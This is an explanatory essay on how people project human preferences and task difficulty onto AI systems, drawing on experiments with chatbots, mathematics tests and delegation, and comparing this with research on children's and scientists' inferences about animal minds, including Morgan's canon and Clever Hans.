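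If the theory is right, people project twice, first when they guess the classifier's answer and again when they interpret the evidence about it. An accurate explanation of what the classifier used can then still mislead people, because they read it as the explanation a person would have given. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made people's predictions worse.

### GPT-4o and later models

The values of r depend on GPT-4o's choices as much as on people's predictions. He and colleagues put the same questions to three other models of the period. Asked to divide 100 tokens, GPT-4o-mini gave 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing. The prediction of 31.68 was nearly perfect for GPT-4o-mini, with an r of 0.94. Participants didn't know which model they were predicting, so it is hard to fault them for missing GPT-4o's 49.

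On two decisions, however, all four models were well below the human average. The models asked for between 150 and 224 tokens to wait the extra 30 days, while people asked for 300 and participants predicted 282. In the guessing game, the models picked between 22 and 34, while people picked 51 and participants predicted 49. These are the most convincing cases of anthropomorphic projection in the experiment, because the predictions would have been far too human for any of the four models.

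All four models are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model. The closest recent work, Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), measures how models choose. It had twelve models choose between investments and found that all of them were averse to risk, though the degree varied between developers. Reordering the options, or adding one that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Buchanan and Foster also gave one model further training until it showed whatever attitude to risk they had chosen. A model's departure from the human average therefore depends on who built it and how the question is presented, so r has to be measured again for each new model. Like He and colleagues, they studied immediate answers, and a model that reasons at length before choosing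 may choose differently.

He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer, because it concerns how people's predictions differ from one another, regardless of what the model does. Even if a model matched the average person exactly, generous and stingy users would each still expect it to be more like themselves than it is.

That could change if AI systems adapt to their users, since users would then be partly right to expect a system to reflect their tastes, though they would still have to convey them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people communicated their preferences to an AI system better through example choices than through written instructions, and that as few as two choices were as informative as a written prompt. But people misjudged how well the two methods worked and often chose the less accurate one. Helping to design the system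 may not make them better judges. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports that participants were excited when an agent they had helped design agreed with them, and that they may have given these successes more weight than the failures when judging how well it represented them.

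## How a few successes or failures change beliefs about an AI's ability

He and colleagues asked people what a chatbot would choose. When people are deciding whether to use a chatbot, they more often want to know what it will get right, and they usually have only a few of its answers to go on. They project here too, but they project their sense of which tasks are hard instead of their preferences.

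### One ability and one order of difficulty

Suppose Ines lets the household robot do the washing-up. It is either capable or clumsy, and she starts with even odds. She reckons that a capable robot would wash a plastic bowl without dropping it 99% of the time, and a crystal wine glass 60% of the time. For a clumsy robot, her figures are 80% and 10%. A single observation would then change her opinion like this:

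| What the robot does | Likelihood ratio (capable to clumsy) | Probability that it is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Washes the bowl | 99 to 80 | 55% |
| Drops the bowl | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Washes the glass | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Drops the glass | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Ines lowers her estimate of the robot's ability much more if it drops the bowl than if it drops the glass, and raises it much more if it washes the glass than if it washes the bowl. She assumes that the robot has a single level of ability and that bowls are easier than glasses for everyone. Both assumptions work fairly well for people. Examiners rely on them when they score school tests, because a pupil who can solve a hard equation can nearly always solve an easy one. But a robot might grip a hard glass securely and let a soft plastic bowl slip. Dropping the bowl would then reveal little about how it handles glasses, yet Ines would be 95%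 sure that it was clumsy.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They define the human difficulty of a task as the share of people who fail it, and suppose that a person judges how hard the task is for an AI system by mixing two things:

perceived difficulty = λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for the AI)

The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more projection. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by imagining someone who starts by assuming that tasks are as hard for the AI as for humans, then gets a noisy hint about how hard they are for the AI. The noisier the hint, the less she should rely on it and the higher λ should be. So projecting human difficulty onto an AI can be a sensible response to poor information, even when it leads to wrong predictions.

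### A mathematics test

To see whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, covering fourth grade to high school. Adults recruited online got 67% right on average. Everyone who tried the easiest problems got them right, while 92% of those who tried the hardest one got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level, however hard people found them, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

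Another group of people then tried ten of the problems themselves and, after each one, predicted how an agent had done on it. Of these people, 222 made predictions about a randomly chosen person and 911 about ChatGPT. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, expected success fell by about 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People thought ChatGPT would solve roughly 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Its actual success rate was flat across difficulty levels, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

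The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep, which might mean that people only half projected. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest instead that people think machines are better at mathematics than the average person. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT, so participants may have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics. The comparison isn't conclusive, because any group of high estimates will cluster near 100% and flatten the line, and 43% of all the predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%.

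Participants next estimated the agent's chances on another problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and revised their estimate. They reacted much as Ines does in the table. The researchers estimated that a success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised expectations of ChatGPT about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% fail. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

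A simpler explanation, that participants relied on how similar the problems were, fits the result for successes but not the one for failures. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so they may have thought a success on another hard problem was more relevant, without any idea of general ability. But if only similarity mattered, a failure on a hard problem should have lowered expectations more than a failure on an easy one, and it lowered them less. Participants may have considered both similarity and general ability, which would also explain why difficulty mattered less after a failure.

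### Sixty rounds of delegation

One result is very little evidence, so Dreyfuss and Raux also tested what happens when people see many. Participants chose sixty times whether to give a mathematics problem to a random person or to an AI system, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Half were grade-school problems with a blue border, and half were high-school problems with a green one. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. Participants then decided whether people or the AI should solve ten more problems of each colour, for a larger reward.

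Someone who projects fully can't settle on the best policy. If she gives the AI only green problems, she sees it succeed far more often than people do and concludes that it is more able than they are. She treats ability as a single quantity, so she expects the AI to be better at the blue problems too and hands those over as well. She can also get stuck never using the AI, because then she sees nothing that would improve her low opinion of it.

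The researchers expected people to project less onto an AI that seemed less human. They introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and to others as a "black box", with no human references. Of the 59 participants with Morgan, 34% ended up giving the AI everything, compared with 15% of the 58 with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group.

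The second of these findings is fragile, because it did not appear in an earlier sample of 309 people. There the black box reduced over-adoption but did not make the best policy more common, apparently because many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people. Dreyfuss and Raux then ran the experiment again with the smaller group, this time telling participants the school level of each colour. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which could have discouraged them from giving it every problem, but the effect remained when the researchers adjusted for those expectations. The best evidence that the description reduced projection is that, by the end of the sixty rounds, a participant's opinion of the black box on blue problems no longer predicted their opinion of it on green ones, whereas the two opinions of Morgan were still related.

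Giving Morgan, the AI, all of the final twenty problems was also only a small mistake. It would solve 13.2 of them on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 if people were given them all. With these success rates, someone who stopped using the AI altogether after a few silly errors would solve far fewer problems than someone who used it too much.

### A chatbot that answered the wrong question

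Dreyfuss and Raux studied that kind of rejection with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to one of a stock of prewritten answers that staff have checked, so when it fails, it gives good advice about something else. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Both replies are useless, but a person who was half listening could easily give the first.

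The researchers chose five pairs of real failures in which users had asked the same thing. Parents had rated the two replies in each pair equally useless, but had said a reasonable person would be much more likely to misunderstand the question in one way than in the other. Another 905 people, all parents or hoping to be, then read three useful replies followed by two failures. Their estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more when the failures were of the less reasonable kind, and their trust fell 75% more. When the researchers offered everyone a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% chose Dewey after the reasonable failures and 39% after the unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the evidence about real use is much weaker than the evidence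 about interest.

A person who answered a question about car seats with advice about baby food would have to be badly confused. Participants seem to have thought Dewey was too, much as Ines might have blamed a stupid housemate for the bread in the dishwasher. They could instead have concluded that Dewey misreads questions in ways that people don't, which would leave open how often it does so. Users rate most of its answers as very useful.

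Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call any of this a bias. A typical user has no idea which tasks resemble the ones a system was trained on, and human performance is her only guide. If she instead learned about each task separately and assumed nothing about the rest, she would avoid false generalisations but need far more experience to find out what the system was good for.

### From one question to another

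The mathematics problems were all of one kind, so it was natural to treat skill at them as a single ability. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise across different subjects. They coined the term "human generalisation function" for how a person who has seen a system answer one question changes their belief about how it will answer another. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

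To measure the function, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. The 16,347 questions came from 79 standard tests of language models, in subjects ranging from law to logical puzzles. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate, so they trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would change someone's estimate, and used those pairs more often. They collected 18,972 judgements.

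People's generalisations were consistent enough to predict. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the first answer was correct managed 60%. BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry is likely to change what people expect on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change what they expect on arithmetic. A right answer to a simple question about colours does little to change expectations on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to change them.

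BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. The stronger response to wrong answers isn't necessarily an over-reaction, since someone who already expected a right answer learns more from a wrong one.

These generalisations can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones and get wrong answers, whereas she would use the first model only for arithmetic.

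Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with what BERT predicted people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. The researchers then weighted mistakes so heavily that a user should be 99% confident before relying on a model. GPT-4 now came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

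The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gap between first and last is about one point in a hundred, and nobody in the study relied on a model for anything. The score also adjusts for how many questions each model got wrong, so making fewer mistakes didn't raise GPT-4's score. With the heaviest weighting, the score mostly measures how much people doubted wrong answers. They doubted GPT-4's wrong answers slightly less than Alpaca's, but a user of Alpaca would have seen more wrong answers.

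The lack of updating between random questions does show that people don't treat everything a model does as a sign of one general ability. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people think of several abilities, some more closely related than others, so that skill at mathematics implies skill at physics but not at literature. People may see these abilities as more closely related in machines than in humans. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimate how another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. Participants expected the AI to do better than a person and to vary less from subject to subject. Some also learned the true scores after every set of 12 questions, but after sixteen sets they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6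 questions higher than people with similar scores.

### Weaker reactions than expected

If errors on easy tasks are so damaging, people should pay less for a tool that makes them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Some participants saw failures only on the simplest diagrams, and others only on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers set the price at random and let a participant buy if her bid was at least that high, so it made sense to bid what she thought the chance was worth.

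More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants bid about as much after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) as after errors on hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the data are compatible with a true difference of three cents, as much as two additional errors lowered bids for the tool. Participants' general expectations of AI did fall slightly further after easy errors than after hard ones, as projection predicts. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The other participants may have already known that AI can fail at simple tasks.

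Anthis and colleagues offer an explanation based on how clear the pattern of errors was. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. The diagram tool was nearly as easy to understand. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, with all the failures at one end, and got a summary afterwards. A participant who had learned that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid low for those and high for complex ones, so her average bid across both kinds might not change. Dewey's readers saw only two failures, with no pattern that would help them predict the next one.

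Other experiments suggest that people react too little to evidence about AI in general. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar (where it was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and questions about pictures (90%). They did ten rounds of each task, and after every round they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

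The researchers compared each change in these estimates with the change that Bayes' rule required:

change = (outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is the number of answers that a person's initial belief is worth. (In the calculation about tea drinkers, a uniform prior was worth two.) Suppose someone starts at 70% and her belief is worth four answers. One right answer should raise it to 76%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 56%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as they should have. In this example, she would move to about 73% after a right answer or 63% after a wrong one.

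Biswas and colleagues found n₀ by asking people beforehand what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The benchmark therefore depends on how well people could predict their own reactions. Answers to these hypothetical questions are noisy, and noise in a benchmark makes the measured reactions look weaker than they are, so the real shortfall may be smaller than a half.

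Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in the assistant than another participant started the next task 3 to 4 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because participants knew that one assistant was doing all three tasks, and its performance on grammar was some evidence of how well it worked until they had tried it on travel planning. They carried over much more than people who saw one answer in Vafa and colleagues' study, perhaps because ten answers make a stronger impression.

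In a third experiment, people reacted differently to the same evidence depending on where they thought it came from. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810. Each person saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and said after each one whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers described the sequences as stock-market predictions by an AI model, predictions by a person, or rolls of dice against a hidden threshold.

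More people counted on another success after a sequence of mostly successes than after one of mostly failures. The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The dice result is clearly different from the other two, but the gap between AI and human forecasters was statistically significant only in a regression using every decision, not in a simpler test comparing each person's average reaction. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", somewhere between a person and a device, though on these figures it is much closer to the person.

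### Over-reacting and under-reacting at once

The same person can read too much into Dewey's reply about baby food and too little into ten rounds of grammar. The two findings are compatible because Biswas and colleagues measured the average size of people's reactions, while Dreyfuss and Raux measured how the reactions differed between kinds of error.

Suppose that bowls and glasses are equally hard for Ines's robot, and that a clumsy robot drops either one twice as often as a capable robot does. After either drop, her even odds that the robot is capable should become 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. But her table gives a likelihood ratio of 1 to 20 for a dropped bowl and 4 to 9 for a dropped glass. Suppose too that she is cautious and gives all evidence half its proper weight, which means taking the square root of each ratio. The bowl then counts as about 1 to 4.5 and the glass as 2 to 3. Although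 she is equally cautious both times, she over-reacts to the dropped bowl, ending up at 18%, and under-reacts to the dropped glass, ending up at 40%.

A reaction can also be too strong for one task and too weak for another. If the robot dropped the bowl because it can't grip soft plastic, Ines should expect it to drop most plastic things and hardly change her mind about glass. If she lowers her opinion of its general ability instead, she may still trust it too much with plastic jugs and keep it away from wine glasses it would handle well.

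Dreyfuss and Raux also model an AI system that improves over the years. A firm that projects will start using it too late, because the system's failures on easy tasks make it seem worse than people at everything. Once the system seems more able than people overall, the firm will use it for everything, including the tasks that people still do better.

### Whether human difficulty predicts AI performance now

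How much harm these errors do depends on how differently tasks rank in difficulty for an AI and for people. The flat results on the mathematics test came from a model now more than three years old, and Dreyfuss and Raux present them as an illustration. Researchers call the uneven abilities of AI systems "jagged" because a system can do very well at one task and fail at another that looks easier.

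Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute the unevenness to gaps in the training data. Text seldom records how people checked their work, noticed they were stuck or decided to try something else. As an example, they asked several leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames in which White can mate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but often supplied positions that break the rules of chess. In one, Black was already in check on White's turn. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would have checked that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues expect this fault to disappear in later models, but think the next one will still be hard to predict.

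Human difficulty is still a good guide to machine difficulty when the same conditions make a task hard for both. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) lists poor light, motion blur and distance among the conditions in which AI systems fail to spot objects, all of which also make objects harder for people to see. A passenger who excuses a train's camera for missing someone in the dark, but not in daylight, is projecting human difficulty onto the machine, probably correctly.

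Task length is another useful guide, because in software, models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Mythos can complete half of those that take 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues discuss a simple explanation by the philosopher Toby Ord. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole task right with probability pⁿ. At 95% a step, it would complete 60% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of forty-step tasks. Models since GPT-4 have done better than this rule predicts, but their success rate still falls faster on very long tasks than people's does, perhaps because people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Someone who pictured Mythos as a human programmer who finishes half of 16-hour tasks would therefore expect too much of it on a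 job lasting weeks.

How hard tasks are for humans can be a much poorer guide to an AI's ability across different kinds of task. Dreyfuss and Raux give an example from ChatGPT's early years, when it passed a business-school course in operations management but failed to count the letter r in "strawberry". Anyone who heard about the course and thought of ability as one quantity would have trusted ChatGPT to count the letters. Models have improved greatly since then, but in August 2026 Mineault and colleagues still judged that people have badly wrong intuitions about how an AI system's behaviour will carry over from one task to another.

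## What children and scientists infer about animal minds

Almost everyone who uses language models is new to them, which makes it hard to find out how years of experience change what people project onto them. People's experience of animals varies much more. Some children grow up hunting and fishing, while others see few animals outside zoos and picture books. Scientists have argued since Darwin's time about how to study animal minds without reading their own into them.

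### An organ few people have heard of

In a study published in 1985, the psychologist Susan Carey taught children and adults in Boston about the omentum, an obscure organ in the abdomen. She told some participants that people have one, some that dogs do, and some that bees do. A day or two later, she asked which other things, from aardvarks to flowers, had one. Hardly anyone could know the answer, so the replies showed how far each participant would extend a fact about one creature to others.

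Ross, Medin and colleagues, in *Cultural and Experiential Differences in the Development of Folk Biological Induction*, report that six-year-olds who had learned that people had the organ extended it to dogs 76% of the time, while those who had learned that dogs had it extended it to people only 41% of the time. The gap was wider with bees, at 59% from people to bees and 12% from bees to people. Four-year-olds generalised readily from people but very little from dogs or bees. Medin and Waxman (2006), in *Interpreting Asymmetries of Projection in Children’s Inductive Reasoning*, point out that children this age were even more likely to attribute the organ to bugs after learning about people than after learning about bees. Adults generalised broadly whether they had learned about a person or a dog.

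Carey concluded that young children have no separate understanding of biology. They understand people as having thoughts and wants, and they work out what other creatures are like by comparing them with people. *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) adds that four- and five-year-olds typically don't realise that all animals have babies, which suggests that they mean something different by "animal" than adults do. If she is right, every child has to unlearn using people as the model for all other creatures.

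### Goldfish, bears and picture books

Perhaps children generalise from whatever they know best, and city children know only people well. The psychologist Kayoko Inagaki tested this with Japanese kindergartners, some of whom had raised goldfish. When she asked about a frog, children with and without this experience often reasoned from people, but those who had raised goldfish were more likely to reason from goldfish too.

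Ross and colleagues compared 242 children from Boston, the small Wisconsin town of Shawano, and the neighbouring Menominee reservation. They concluded that only the urban children showed early human-centred reasoning. Their results for the youngest Boston children are poor evidence for that conclusion, because those children extended properties almost indiscriminately, from people to pencils as often as from people to raccoons. The procedure also differed from Carey's, since each child learned about five different things in turn and answered immediately.

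Medin, Waxman and colleagues (2010), in *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children’s Reasoning*, therefore went back to something close to Carey's procedure. They interviewed 381 children in Chicago, in Shawano and on the Menominee reservation, and looked for two signs of human-centred reasoning. The results for the four- and five-year-olds were:

| Community | Generalised more to other animals from people than from dogs | Generalised more from people to dogs than from dogs to people |
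|---|---|---|
| Urban (Chicago) | Yes | Yes |
| Rural European American | No | Yes |
| Rural Menominee | Yes | No |

Neither rural group showed both signs, so the full pattern is not universal, though each group showed one. Each condition had only 20 to 28 children of this age, and the difference between the two rural groups in the last column could be due to chance.

Contact with animals doesn't neatly explain these results either. About three-quarters of the Menominee children had been fishing, compared with a third of the Chicago children, yet the youngest Menominee children still generalised better from people than from dogs. Medin and colleagues also found that owning a pet made no reliable difference. Culture may be part of the reason. In the Menominee origin story, people came from the bear. The youngest Menominee children extended the organ from people to bears 86% of the time, compared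 with 67% in Chicago and 52% among the Menominee's neighbours in Shawano.

Rural children might also start out human-centred and outgrow it sooner, so a better test of Carey's theory is whether city children show the pattern when they are younger. Boise State Public Radio's *Humans Are Animals, Too* (2016) describes an experiment in which Patricia Herrmann, Waxman and Medin asked 64 urban children, aged three or five, to generalise in the same way. The five-year-olds generalised more from people to other animals than the reverse, but the three-year-olds generalised equally in both directions. This is the best evidence that city children acquire the pattern instead of starting with it. In another study, of 44 people from an indigenous community in Argentina's Chaco forest, neither the children nor the adults showed the pattern.

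Picture books may be one source of the pattern. In *Humans (really) are animals* (2014), Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues taught 62 urban five-year-olds a new property of people or of dogs, then read to them for three minutes. Some heard a story about the Berenstain Bears, who wear clothes and have birthday parties, and others heard an animal encyclopaedia's account of real bears. After the story, children extended the property to other animals 83% of the time if they had learned it about people and 54% if about dogs. After the encyclopaedia, the figures were 87% and 81%.

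Urban five-year-olds usually show the human-centred pattern anyway, so the encyclopaedia probably weakened it, rather than the story creating it. However, the experiment had no group that read nothing. The difference between the books was also not statistically reliable on one of the main measures, which compared how much children generalised from people to dogs and from dogs to people. Still, if a few minutes with an encyclopaedia can weaken the pattern, five-year-olds can evidently think of animals in more than one way.

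All these researchers treat children's reluctance to generalise from dogs to people as a sign that children use people as their model for animals. Medin and Waxman suggest instead that the question reminds children that people are special. Children's remarks during a related experiment fit this explanation. They often said that humans are not animals when they had learned about an animal first and then had to judge people, but almost never when they had learned about people first. So this apparent anthropomorphism may partly be a refusal to see animal traits in humans, which is one half of what de Waal calls anthropodenial.

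### Judging minds by resemblance

A child who thinks dogs have the same organs as people may not think they can feel embarrassed. The better evidence on how people judge animal minds comes from adults, who seem to rely on an animal's resemblance to people, much as they project more onto people who resemble them. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) review studies, including Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli (1993), that found people attribute more human mental states to an animal the more it looks and behaves like a person. Similar preferences affect conservation. People will pay more to protect vertebrates than invertebrates, regardless of the animals' role in their ecosystems, and species that are related to us or look like us get a larger share of public money.

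Resemblance is a sensible guide to an animal's mind if whatever makes two animals look alike also makes them think alike. But people don't seem to rely on it equally for every part of the mind. *Animal Awareness. Current Perceptions and Historical Perspective* describes a survey in which people considered animals more likely to be continuous with us in emotion than in intellect. The first scientists to study whether this is true also relied on resemblance.

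### Romanes's cat and Morgan's dog

George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, was perhaps the first scientist to study animal intelligence in the light of evolution. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), he collected anecdotes of clever behaviour. To explain them, he asked what would be going on in his own mind if he had acted that way, and attributed something similar to the animal. In one case, a cat opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost. Romanes supposed that the cat had seen people use the latch and had reasoned that a paw could do what a hand does.

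An anecdote like this usually describes only the finished performance. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan watched from the beginning as his dog Tony learned to open a gate. Tony kept putting his head between the railings in different places until he happened to lift the latch and the gate swung open. Over the following weeks he made fewer useless attempts and eventually went straight to the latch. Someone who saw only the last performance could easily have thought that he understood latches. To find out whether Romanes's cat understood them, an observer would need to have seen her earlier attempts or to give her a latch that worked differently. A cat that understood latches should open the new one much sooner than a cat that had learned a lucky movement.

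In 1894 Morgan published the rule that psychologists now call Morgan's canon, which is that an observer should not attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if one lower on the psychological scale could account for it. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* argues that psychologists have long misrepresented this as a rule in favour of simple explanations. The simplest explanation of how the cat opened the latch is arguably that she understood it, since the alternative requires a history of accidents. Others have taken the canon to forbid mental explanations altogether. Curry rejects that reading too, in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief*, and Morgan himself thought that people had to start from the human mind because it was the only one they knew at first hand. He later added that the canon does not rule out a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

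Clatterbuck and Sober find a good argument for Morgan's canon in his views on evolution. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower ones, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If a dog does nothing that trial and error couldn't produce, the ability to reason would have given its ancestors no advantage, so it probably never evolved. But this argument depends on everything the dog does, so it gives much less support to a conclusion drawn from how the dog opens one gate.

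When a lower and a higher faculty would both produce the behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 1, so observing it doesn't change a researcher's prior. Morgan's canon tells her to lean towards the lower faculty, which is why many philosophers, including Fitzpatrick in *Against Morgan's Canon*, now reject it as a general rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a narrower use that is easier to defend. If researchers already know that a species can learn by association, they should rule out that explanation before inferring something more sophisticated.

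### Clever Hans

The most famous example of an overlooked lower explanation is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, had spent years educating by 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, spell words from a table of letters, tell which day of the week a date fell on and identify musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was absent, which made deliberate fraud unlikely. One of them, a zoologist called Schillings, arrived as a sceptic and was soon bringing guests to see the horse every day.

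In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found neither deliberate signals nor unintentional signs of any familiar kind. Many people took this to mean that the horse, Hans, could think. Some zoologists welcomed him as evidence for Darwin's view that human and animal minds are essentially similar. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, one of the thirteen, was more cautious, but he had worked out how a horse might acquire the concept of number and was willing to believe that Hans had done so if nothing else explained the facts.

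Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that settled the matter. Pfungst (1911) explains in *Clever Hans* that he put up a tent in von Osten's courtyard to keep out distractions and befriended the horse so that Hans would answer him as readily as von Osten. He then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For example, he held up numbered cards that only Hans could see. To test addition, he and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or mood.

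| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans could not read, add or count. When the card showed an 8, the horse tapped 14 times if von Osten didn't know the number and 8 times if he did. Hans got four out of fourteen questions about dates right without the questioner's help, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four dates. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, the keeper and the horse both failed.

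These tests showed that Hans depended on somebody who knew the answer, but they did not show how. Pfungst planned to eliminate the horse's senses one at a time and began with a pair of large blinders, which showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. Pfungst soon discovered that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and involuntarily raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping at this movement. Stumpf had expected something like a faint whisper, because he didn't believe that a horse could see movements too small for a circus manager to notice.

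Thousands of people had watched Hans give correct answers, but in nearly every case somebody present had known the answer. A horse that could add and a horse that watched the questioner would both have been right about 98% of the time, so each correct answer had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and months of exhibitions did little to distinguish the two explanations. If nobody present knew the answer, a horse that could add would be wrong about 2% of the time and a horse that relied on the questioner about 90% of the time, so each wrong answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1 to 45. Two such errors, which a few minutes of testing could produce, should have moved someone from odds of 100 to 1 that Hans could add to odds of about 1 to 20.

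Not everyone was persuaded. Von Osten went on exhibiting Hans, and some visitors who knew which movements to look for still couldn't see them and rejected the explanation. The questioners had also been wrong about their own behavior, having honestly assured everybody that they gave no sign. Hans's admirers were looking for a human talent and overlooked his real one, which was reading tiny movements better than any of them could.

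### Similar behaviour with different causes

Pfungst's method works when an animal may be getting help from a person, but it is less useful when the behaviour is the animal's own and the dispute is about its cause. Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone (2000), in *Toward a Science of Other Minds*, argue that psychologists since Darwin have relied on two shaky assumptions to infer animal minds. One is that introspection reliably tells people which of their mental states cause which behaviour. The other is that when animals behave as people do, similar mental states cause the behaviour.

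Povinelli and colleagues' main example is whether chimpanzees understand that others see. Chimpanzees, like people, turn to look where someone else is looking. A person who does this may say she wanted to know what the other had seen, but she may have turned her head before she had that thought. The researchers propose that our ancestors followed one another's gaze long before they could think about seeing, and that people now explain the old habit in terms of the newer ability. If so, chimpanzees could follow another's gaze without understanding that others see.

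In the 1990s, Povinelli tested whether young chimpanzees understand what people can see by letting them beg for food from one of two people. They begged as readily from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone who could see them, although they preferred a person who faced them to one whose back was turned. Other researchers replied that asking a generous human for food is an odd task for a chimpanzee. When they had chimpanzees compete for food instead, a subordinate animal tended to go for pieces that a dominant rival couldn't see.

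Both sides could explain that result. The subordinate may have understood what its rival could see, or it may have learned, without any idea of seeing, that dominant animals attack when there is a clear line between their eyes and the food. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested a way to separate these explanations. An experimenter lets an animal discover whether it can see through an unfamiliar object, then tests what it expects of another individual behind it. The other individual's outward behaviour gives no clue about whether it can see, so the animal would have to draw on its own experience.

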